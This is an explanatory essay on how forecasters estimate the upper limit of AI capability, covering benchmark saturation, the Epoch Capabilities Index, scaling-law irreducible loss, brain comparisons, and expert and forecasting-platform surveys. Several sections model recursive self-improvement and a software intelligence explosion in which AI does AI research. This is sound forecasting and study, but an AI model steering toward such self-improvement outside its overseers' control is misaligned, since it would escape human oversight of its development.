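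A percentage score flattens instead, and it can flatten well below 100 if some of the questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software problems and runs tests on their solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the 138, or 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up about 16 percent of the whole set, so a perfect programmer might score only about 84 percent. A model could score higher if it had seen the expected solutions in training, and the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems, so a score above 84 percent might reflect memorization rather than better programming.

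FrontierMath had a similar fault. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 19 of its 50 Tier 4 problems. If the expected answers to all 19 were wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62 percent on the old version. Some of the errors may have been less serious, but an S-curve fitted to the old scores could still have shown a limit caused by the answer key.

A test's set-up can affect the result as much as its questions can. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which leaves about 37 points of room to improve, and 99.9 percent with a more generous harness, which leaves almost none. A chart that mixed the two could show a sudden leap followed by a plateau, even though both scores came from the same model on the same day.

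### Joining many tests on one scale

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by combining tests, so that a harder one takes over when models master an easier one. This is how the Epoch Capabilities Index works. Anson Ho and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has an ability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

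score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI has a computer find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores together. The table shows what the formula predicts for two tests, with an α of 0.1 chosen for illustration:

| Ability | Test with difficulty 150 | Test with difficulty 190 |
|---|---|---|
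| 150 | 50% | 2% |
| 160 | 73% | 5% |
| 170 | 88% | 12% |
| 180 | 95% | 27% |
| 190 | 98% | 50% |

Ability rises by ten points in each row. On the easier test, the gain shrinks from 23 percentage points to three, which looks like a plateau, while on the harder test it grows from three to 23. The two tests can be placed on the same scale if some models have taken both. If a model scores 88 percent on the easier test and 12 percent on the harder one, and both tests have a slope of 0.1, their difficulties must be 40 points apart. The scale can continue upwards as long as someone writes harder tests and some models take both the old ones and the new.

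Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend of 14 to 15 since 2024, so the index shows no plateau either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

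The index can't show an upper limit, because C has no maximum in the formula. Epoch AI chose the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Neither number measures how much ability is possible. If a model passed every question on every test, raising its estimated ability would always improve the formula's fit, so the scores could show only that its ability was very high. Faulty questions can also make a model's ability look lower than it is. If the answer key were wrong for 5 percent of the questions on the easier test in the table, a perfect system would score 95 percent, and that test alone would put its ability at about 179, however capable it was.

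Even if the index rises in a straight line, usefulness may not rise by equal amounts. A ten-point rise multiplies the odds of success on the tests in the table by 2.7, but its effect on scientific research could be large or very small.

### The loss that training cannot remove

There is one trend in AI whose formula does include a limit. When developers first train a language model, they measure its *loss*, a penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. If the model gave that token a probability p, the loss is −ln p, and developers average this over a large amount of text. *Scaling laws* describe how the average falls as models grow and learn from more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and arrived at

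loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D here is the number of tokens it learns from. As both grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero, leaving 1.69, the *irreducible loss*. It exists because text is partly unpredictable, as when a sentence could continue equally well with "large" or "big". Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about irreducible error in forecasting is based on the same idea.

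Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten, which takes about 100 times as much computing, would reduce the loss to 1.81, and a second tenfold increase in both would reduce it to 1.75. Chinchilla assigned the correct token a probability of about 14 percent on average (a geometric mean), and the best possible model would assign it about 18 percent.

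Nobody has observed the 1.69. It comes from extending a fitted curve, as Pearl and Reed's 197 million did, so it doesn't establish that an upper limit is close. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the original charts, fitted the same formula again, and got an irreducible loss of 1.82. The new fit reduces Chinchilla's distance from the limit from 0.25 to 0.16, although the underlying experiments are the same.

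A limit on loss is also a poor guide to the limit on capability. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a proof is correct. A weak model gives the right token a probability of 1 percent, a strong model gives it 90 percent, and they predict every other token equally well. Their average losses differ by only 0.0045, but the weak model usually fails to prove the theorem and the strong model usually succeeds.

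After this stage, developers also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have written the same words. The irreducible loss on human text therefore does not limit what a model can learn this way. Even a model trained only to predict can outperform the people who produced its data. The models trained on weak players' chess games could not predict every move, because people choose different moves in the same position, but they did not have to copy the players' mistakes when they played.

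## How do models of AI progress include a limit nobody has observed?

Data on past progress don't show where AI's upper limit is, but forecasters can estimate it in other ways and include the estimate in their models. Some compare AI with the human brain, and others ask how long companies can keep adding chips, power, data and money. The most ambitious models simulate *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, and forecasters have to guess how much room for improvement there is.

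### Starting from the brain

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, compares two ways to forecast AI: extending its past progress, and working out from first principles how hard a task is. He thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and first principles are much better for tasks it can't yet do. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, and extended their answers to estimate that getting there would take a century or more. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, extended the trend in computer hardware, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Kurzweil's date looks more plausible today than Hanson's. He also extrapolated, but from the growth of computing power rather than from progress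 in what AI could do.

Erdil uses the human brain to estimate what would be enough for a neural network to match people at any cognitive task they can do. Erdil argues that the network needs no more than 10¹⁵ operations a second to run, 10²⁴ operations to train, as much data as a person takes in, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. The training figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years. For most tasks, developers can already supply everything except the algorithm.

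Evolution found such an algorithm, and the laws of thermodynamics imply that it used far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations. Developers have used at most about 10³⁰ so far. Erdil therefore assumes that the total needed to find one lies between those two figures, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the remaining 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20 percent chance of success. He halves this to 10 percent in case the model is wrong. But he argues that the real chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

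These figures depend on spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude, and nothing about the brain justifies that. The comparison also gives only a minimum for AI's upper limit. Brains exist, so a physical system can do what brains do, but we can't infer from that how much more another system could do.

The brain is therefore more useful for forecasting when AI will reach human level than where it will stop improving. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes several forecasts of this kind. Ajeya Cotra's forecast used comparisons with the brain to estimate the computing needed for training, and had a median of 2050. Two later models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, kept her method for estimating the computing that AGI needs and added the effect of AI doing part of the research, which brings the date forward.

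### Chips, power, data and money

Modellers usually represent practical limits as slower growth in a model's inputs. For example, Genewein and colleagues' estimate of yearly growth in effective compute includes a factor of 2.5 for higher spending. A modeller who expects investors to stop raising their spending can leave that factor out, which reduces growth over five years from about 180,000-fold to about 1,800-fold.

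Spending cannot grow at that rate for long. If an industry spends $100 billion on chips this year and multiplies its spending by 2.5 every year, it will spend nearly $10 trillion five years from now, close to a third of annual US economic output. How long investors will keep funding this growth depends on how much AI earns, and Genewein and colleagues consider that hard to predict.

Training data may also run short. By one estimate, developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade. Models can produce new training data by solving problems or acting in simulations, but they can get worse if they train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output. Chips, energy and data centre sites could also be bottlenecks, and governments could deliberately slow development.

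Genewein and colleagues think growth might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about 1,000. But they consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then. So even a good forecast of the inputs would cover only a few years.

### When AI does the research

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden model what could happen after AI takes over all AI research. A *software intelligence explosion* is a period of very rapid progress in which AI improves AI software. Software here includes algorithms, training data and everything else except computing power, which the model holds fixed. Better software provides more and better AI researchers, which then improve the software further.

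Three quantities largely determine the result:

1. **The initial speed-up.** Davidson and Houlden suppose that AI replaces every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour then rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up much less because experiments still need chips and researchers duplicate one another's work. Answers from five AI researchers implied that software would improve 10 times as fast, or 28 times when they considered each source of speed separately. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
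2. **The returns to research.** They define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Data on image-recognition software gave 1.4. They raised this to about 4, mainly because better software also makes the AI researchers more capable, and then lowered it to 1.2, partly because the amount of hardware would no longer grow. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.
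3. **The distance to the limit.** They assume that software can become between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before improvement stops.

The simulation then proceeds one doubling of software at a time. If one doubling takes a certain time, the next takes that time multiplied by

2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p describes how much extra researchers speed up the work. At its median value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 23 percent faster. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. The next doubling takes 3 percent less time if r is 1.2, 11 percent less if r is 2.4, and 15 percent more if r is 0.6.

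The limit enters the model through r, which falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero when software reaches the limit. The limit therefore slows progress long before software reaches it. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, as in the median case. After a sixth of that distance, or less than two orders of magnitude, r falls below 1 and progress begins to slow. Davidson and Houlden warn that the assumption of a steady decline could be very wrong. r might collapse much earlier, or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

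### Where the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude come from

Davidson and Houlden start with human learning, which takes about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime. They suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

They then ask how far human learning is from the best possible learning, and list seven ways to improve on it:

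| Possible improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Train for much longer than a human lifetime allows | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spend more of the training on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Use better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escape the physical constraints on brains | 3 to 100 times |
| Go beyond the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
| Find fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
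| Coordinate better than people do through language | 3 to 10 times |

The largest estimate comes from the scaling laws for language models. Developers who follow Hoffmann and colleagues' results use about 20 tokens of training data for each parameter. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and if it takes in one piece of data a second, it receives only about 10⁹ in 30 years. By the rule for language models, it should receive two million times as many. A smaller network with more training might therefore do as well as the brain with far less computing, although the rule may not apply to brains.

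Multiplied together, the low estimates come to about four orders of magnitude and the high ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. They then added the gap of two to six orders of magnitude between AI and human learning, which gives the range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this distance as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

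They gave the distance to the limit a *uniform distribution*, in which a limit between 6 and 7 orders of magnitude away is as likely as one between 15 and 16. They gave the other quantities *log-uniform distributions*, in which two ranges are equally likely if the ratio of their endpoints is the same. For example, a speed-up of between 2 and 4 times is as likely as one of between 16 and 32 times.

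Davidson and Houlden then ran the simulation many times, drawing values at random from these distributions. In 57 percent of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18 percent it made at least ten. A year of progress means what better software and more computing power together have recently achieved in a year. They attribute half of that to software, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

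The assumed limit affects the two results quite differently. It is always at least six years of progress away, so it never directly prevents three years of progress. An eightfold software speed-up lasting a year would produce four years of overall progress without any further acceleration. But 40 percent of the uniform distribution lies below ten years. AI cannot make ten years of progress in those runs, so all of the 18 percent must come from the other runs.

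Another version of the model adds a practical limit on chips. Computing power grows 4,096-fold over five years and then stops, while AI gradually takes over the research. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 percent. Davidson and Houlden think it rises because they also used higher values for r and the distance to the limit. They used higher values because this version starts earlier, when software is less advanced.

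All versions assume that more research labour can partly replace computing power for experiments. If it can't, progress would slow sooner. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* concludes from its own and others' research that very rapid improvement after full automation is quite plausible, because the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent it.

### Is the range too narrow?

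In an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why better learning algorithms should make learning at most 30 times as efficient, rather than 300 or 3 million times. As far as the reader knew, physics barely limits this number. Davidson replied that the entry in effect stood for all other possible improvements and was especially poorly grounded. He had collected the figures by asking people to guess and having others review their guesses. He conceded that the simulation greatly understated the uncertainty about the limit, and that a much wider range would be fair and would make extreme outcomes more likely.

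He did not consider this a flaw in the model itself, because anyone can enter their own range and rerun the model. He did so after another reader questioned the reduction from 14 to 10. When he raised the top of the range by six orders of magnitude, the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of 15 years' progress within four months rose from almost zero to about 10 percent.

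Putting in a number for the unobserved limit is useful because it shows which forecasts depend on that number. The limit has little effect on forecasts of whether AI research could soon move several times as fast, but it matters a lot for forecasts of how capable AI will be when the explosion ends, because there the simulation's result mostly reflects the limit the modeler guessed.

Changing the range alone also understates the limit's effect, because Davidson and Houlden used the limit to estimate r as well. They put the limit about ten orders of magnitude away and calculated that r would fall from 1.7 to 1.2 as software improved between 2025 and 2030. With a limit 20 orders of magnitude away, the same calculation would have shown r falling only to about 1.4, and progress would have accelerated more strongly from the start.

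### Why the limit may hardly affect the timing

A simpler formula makes it easier to separate when an explosion happens from how far it goes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of AI's ability, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r describes how strongly greater ability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and the formula makes A infinite at a definite date. Davidson and Houlden's model defines r differently, and their median values correspond to an r of about 1.05 in Ord's formula.

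Suppose A starts at 1. The table gives the time it takes to reach two possible limits if growth follows the formula all the way there:

| r | Time to reach 10⁶ | Time to reach 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8/k | 36.8/k |
| 1.05 | 10.0/k | 16.8/k |
| 1.2 | 4.7/k | 5.0/k |

If time is in years and k is 1, an AI with an r of 1.2 reaches a million after 4.7 years and 10¹⁶ less than four months later. Two forecasters who set the limit at these two levels would predict almost the same end date for the explosion but very different outcomes. When r is 1, the higher limit takes 23 years longer to reach. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the difference is nearly seven years, so their limit would affect the timing even if returns didn't gradually decline.

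Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite, but a formula that eventually fails can still be accurate for most of the growth. Suppose the limit is 10¹⁶ and slows growth as in a logistic curve. When A reaches 10¹⁴, after growing by 14 orders of magnitude, its growth is still only 1 percent slower than the formula predicts.

Ord lists several limits that might stop an intelligence explosion, and most of them lie below the best possible intelligence. Even an ideal neural network might be far worse than another kind of AI running on the same hardware. An explosion could also stop because data on some subjects is missing, or because the first system has a weakness it can't fix. Two explosions starting from different systems could therefore end at different levels.

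The choice of measure also matters. METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite if a model completed every task of the kind METR tests, however long. Ord points out that such a model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. The same model could therefore still have much room to improve on a different measure.

### The time each round takes

Ord's formula treats improvement as continuous, but AI development happens in rounds. An AI system designs a better one, which someone has to train and test before it can design the next. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, A can grow extremely fast but can't become infinite by any particular date, however much each round adds.

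In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so they achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because there is no limit to how short a doubling can be. If a doubling can't take less than a month, growth becomes exponential and stays that way until something else slows it.

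*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how long the rounds take today. Training a leading new model takes about three months, although developers can make some post-training improvements much faster. Putting a new chip design into factories and making enough chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. AI might shorten all of these times, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can shrink to almost nothing.

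If each round takes some minimum time, the distance to the limit affects the timing again. For example, if every round multiplies A by ten and takes at least a month, reaching a million takes at least six months and reaching 10¹⁶ takes at least 16 months. Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI was shortening the rounds, become exponential once they could get no shorter, and level off as A approached a limit. The limit has little effect on timing in the table only because the rounds there can keep getting shorter.

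### From better software to the energy of the sun

A software explosion is only part of what physics would allow, because AI could also design better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much each could add to effective compute:

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
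| Better software | 12 |
| Better chip technology | 6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 |
| More chips, using all the energy of the sun | a further 9 |

AI may have roughly 20 to 30 orders of magnitude of improvement left before it reaches physical limits. The total is about 23 with energy captured on Earth and 32 with all the sun's energy. At the recent rate of one order of magnitude a year, reaching those limits would take two to three decades.

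Some of these estimates are firmer than others. For chips, the note compares today's energy efficiency with Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase information, and assumes each operation erases about ten bits. For chip production, it assumes AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold and solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold. The software estimate relies on the same guesses about human learning as Davidson and Houlden's model, so about half of the 23 orders of magnitude has no basis in a physical law.

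The effect of so much effective compute is even harder to predict. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years every three orders of magnitude brought an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, 23 orders of magnitude would bring almost eight more such advances. But capability might level off while effective compute was still growing, and the last few orders of magnitude would then add very little. In that case, capability would reach its limit far short of the physical limit on computing.

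### Forecasts that leave the limit out

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead uses a model whose equation for software efficiency has no maximum. The model has 33 parameters and forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automated coding and superintelligence. It assumes that research gets harder as software improves, which slows progress, but progress accelerates if AI's skill at choosing experiments improves faster than research gets harder. With values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, the model gives a 38 percent chance that this effect alone is strong enough to keep progress accelerating until it approaches physical limits.

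Leaving out a maximum makes sense if the limit is far above the milestones being forecast. The predicted date of superintelligence would then be the same whether the limit was 10 or 20 orders of magnitude above that level. But if today's methods could not reach superintelligence, the model could give a precise date for something that would never happen.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative with only eight parameters. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research by late 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, a gain of three to seven orders of magnitude. Forethought considers 12 orders of magnitude possible for software, and a limit that far away would probably change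 the forecast little. A limit only two orders of magnitude away would invalidate most of the simulations.

Measurements of recursive self-improvement might eventually replace some of these guesses. Genewein and colleagues point out that such models have no historical precedent to fit, and suggest looking for regular patterns in the early stages that would show when improvement is likely to level off. Ord is more doubtful, because growth over a limited period can't prove what will happen later, and small measurement errors can hide the difference between progress that accelerates and progress that fades. He still suggests requiring companies to report how long they take to train each new model, which they already know.

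## How do experts and forecasting platforms put probabilities on an open question?

Models of AI progress need a figure for the upper limit, and so far a few modellers have guessed it. Surveys and forecasting websites combine guesses from many more people. The question "How capable can AI become?" is too vague for this, because two people could give the same answer and mean different things. A usable question specifies a level of capability and a date by which AI might reach it. It must also allow the answer "never" for people who think AI will stop short of that level.

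*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts could answer "never." The 170 respondents, 31 percent of those invited, gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers put the 50 percent date between 2040 and 2050 and the 90 percent date at 2075. Only 4 percent of the experts said the chance would never reach 50 percent, but 16.5 percent said it would never reach 90. Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers when they calculated the dates, so the dates don't reflect the views of those who most doubted that AI would reach this level.

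### Definitions and dates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines *high-level machine intelligence* as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts even if no employer has replaced anyone. It separately asked when machines could fully automate every occupation.

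The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a question about AGI that covers only mainly non-physical occupations. In each of these occupations, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the report gives a different standard, the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

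The forecasting website Metaculus defines AGI by four tests. A single system must assemble a model car, do well on exam questions and programming problems, and pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises this definition as both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other fields, so AI could be able to do remote office work before it can assemble the model car. But a system could also pass all four tests without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

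| Question | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AGI | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Experts, April and May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

Harder definitions don't always have later forecast dates. The date for AI Impacts' first question is eight years earlier than the Institute's, even though only the AI Impacts question includes physical work. The respondents and question formats also differ.

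AI Impacts' two dates are harder to explain, because they come from the same survey. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it is 56 years later. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says the researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. The dates in the previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), were also far apart, at 2047 and 2116. Quoting only one date from either survey can make the respondents seem to expect these advances much sooner or much later than the other date would suggest.

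The choice of respondents matters too. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Metaculus may have the opposite problem, since 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters considered Metaculus's definition of AGI and gave a median probability of only 25 percent that it would be met by 2048. ChatGPT appeared soon afterwards and led many people to expect AGI sooner, so part of the difference from Metaculus's forecast is due to timing.

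### How answer formats limit the answers

A survey's answer options can exclude some views of the upper limit. In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked which would best match the world. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the list had no "none of these" option. Someone who expected AI to stop improving in 2026 would have had to choose slow progress, so the 28 percent experts gave it doesn't show how likely they thought a plateau was.

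The same post mentions a more extreme effect from 2023, when the Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. It was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. People probably have no settled number in mind for events like this. A low probability that AI will never pass some level could depend just as much on the format, although nobody seems to have tested that.

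The Institute also has to decide who will judge the outcome. It wants to score its forecasters, and in 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress has been rapid. It therefore asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Its report at first presented the result as if experts had given a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why a forecast about a panel differs from a forecast about the world. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. She expects the panel to recognise it 90 percent of the time, and to see it where it hasn't happened 20 percent of the time. The chance that the panel will report rapid progress is then

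0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

The question about shares of the panel asked people to estimate a number of votes rather than a probability, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. The Institute corrected its wording but reasonably said that the error concerned one of 18 questions and didn't affect its main findings. It also defended using questions it can score. titotal accepts that these are useful and suggests also asking people directly what they believe.

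### The 2026 panel

The Institute asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes computer scientists, people who work in the AI industry, economists and policy think tank researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. An earlier survey of the panel, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The public group is mostly people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, and the Institute weights their answers to match the US population.

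Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The median probability was 80 percent for both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the same assumption, experts gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

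A reader could easily take 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But it is a *conditional forecast*, one that applies only if something else is true. For a single person who holds both median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065. This person reaches an even chance when the conditional probability is 62.5 percent, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, the even chance comes around 2057 or 2058. Leaving out the condition makes AGI seem more than seven years closer.

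Even 40 percent may not be the panel's median view, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it comes before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80 and 50 percent, as on the real panel, but the median chance of AGI by 2050 is 27 percent. Other combinations of answers with the same two medians could put it above 40 percent. To find the real panel's median, the Institute would have to multiply each panelist's own figures and then take the median of the results.

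The remaining 20 percent covers AGI that arrives after 2100 and AGI that most panelists refuse to recognise, as well as the chance that AI's upper limit lies below AGI. A panelist who answers 80 percent and trusts the panel's judgement completely can therefore put at most a 20 percent chance on AGI never arriving. One who expects the majority to be wrong one time in ten, in either direction, would also answer 80 percent if she thought AGI had an 87.5 percent chance of arriving by 2100. AGI could also never arrive because of a permanent government ban rather than a limit of the method.

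### Questions about levels beyond human

A survey that asks only about human-level AI provides little information about an upper limit above that level. AI Impacts also asks what would follow. Its 2022 survey received answers from 738 researchers, a response rate of 17 percent. Their median estimate was a 60 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a median of 75 percent for a similar step to superintelligence, also within 30 years.

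These forecasts are conditional too. In the 2022 survey, the median date for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2059. Someone who accepts that date, and the median 60 percent chance of vastly superhuman AI within 30 years of such machines whenever they arrive, must give at least a 30 percent chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2089. The chance is higher if high-level machine intelligence could also arrive between 2059 and 2089. Because the question groups together everything above "vastly better", the answers don't show whether respondents expect AI to stop improving soon after that level or continue for centuries.

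AI Impacts also asks researchers to judge an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, if AI did nearly all research, including research on AI, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in 2022 gave the argument an "about even" chance of being broadly right. AI Impacts put nearly identical questions to 2,778 researchers in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

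Smaller studies have found a similar split. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. All 25 accepted that AI might recursively improve itself, but those at universities were more doubtful of explosive growth than those at AI companies. Company researchers have seen more of the latest systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

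The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent when they assumed that AI could already outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Much of their doubt therefore seems to be about whether AI will get that good at research, which tests can measure over the next few years.

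Other surveys cover method limits, or whether today's methods are enough to reach AGI or superintelligence. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers a similar question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4 percent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. The share who thought a breakthrough was necessary was higher for superintelligence, at 69.6 percent, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

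The 76 and 52 percent figures for doubt about current methods aren't directly comparable, because the samples and definitions differ and the second survey offered a "might be enough" option that some of the first survey's doubters could have chosen. Cybernews also found that 22.3 percent of its respondents believed AGI already exists, while 3.9 percent, or four people, believed nobody can build it. In a sample this small, a few different respondents would change that last figure considerably. Still, it seems common for researchers to believe that today's methods will fall short but rare for them to believe that AGI is impossible.

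### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some short-term AI forecasts can now be checked against what happened, though forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people with what had happened by the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and most had some experience in AI.

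| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

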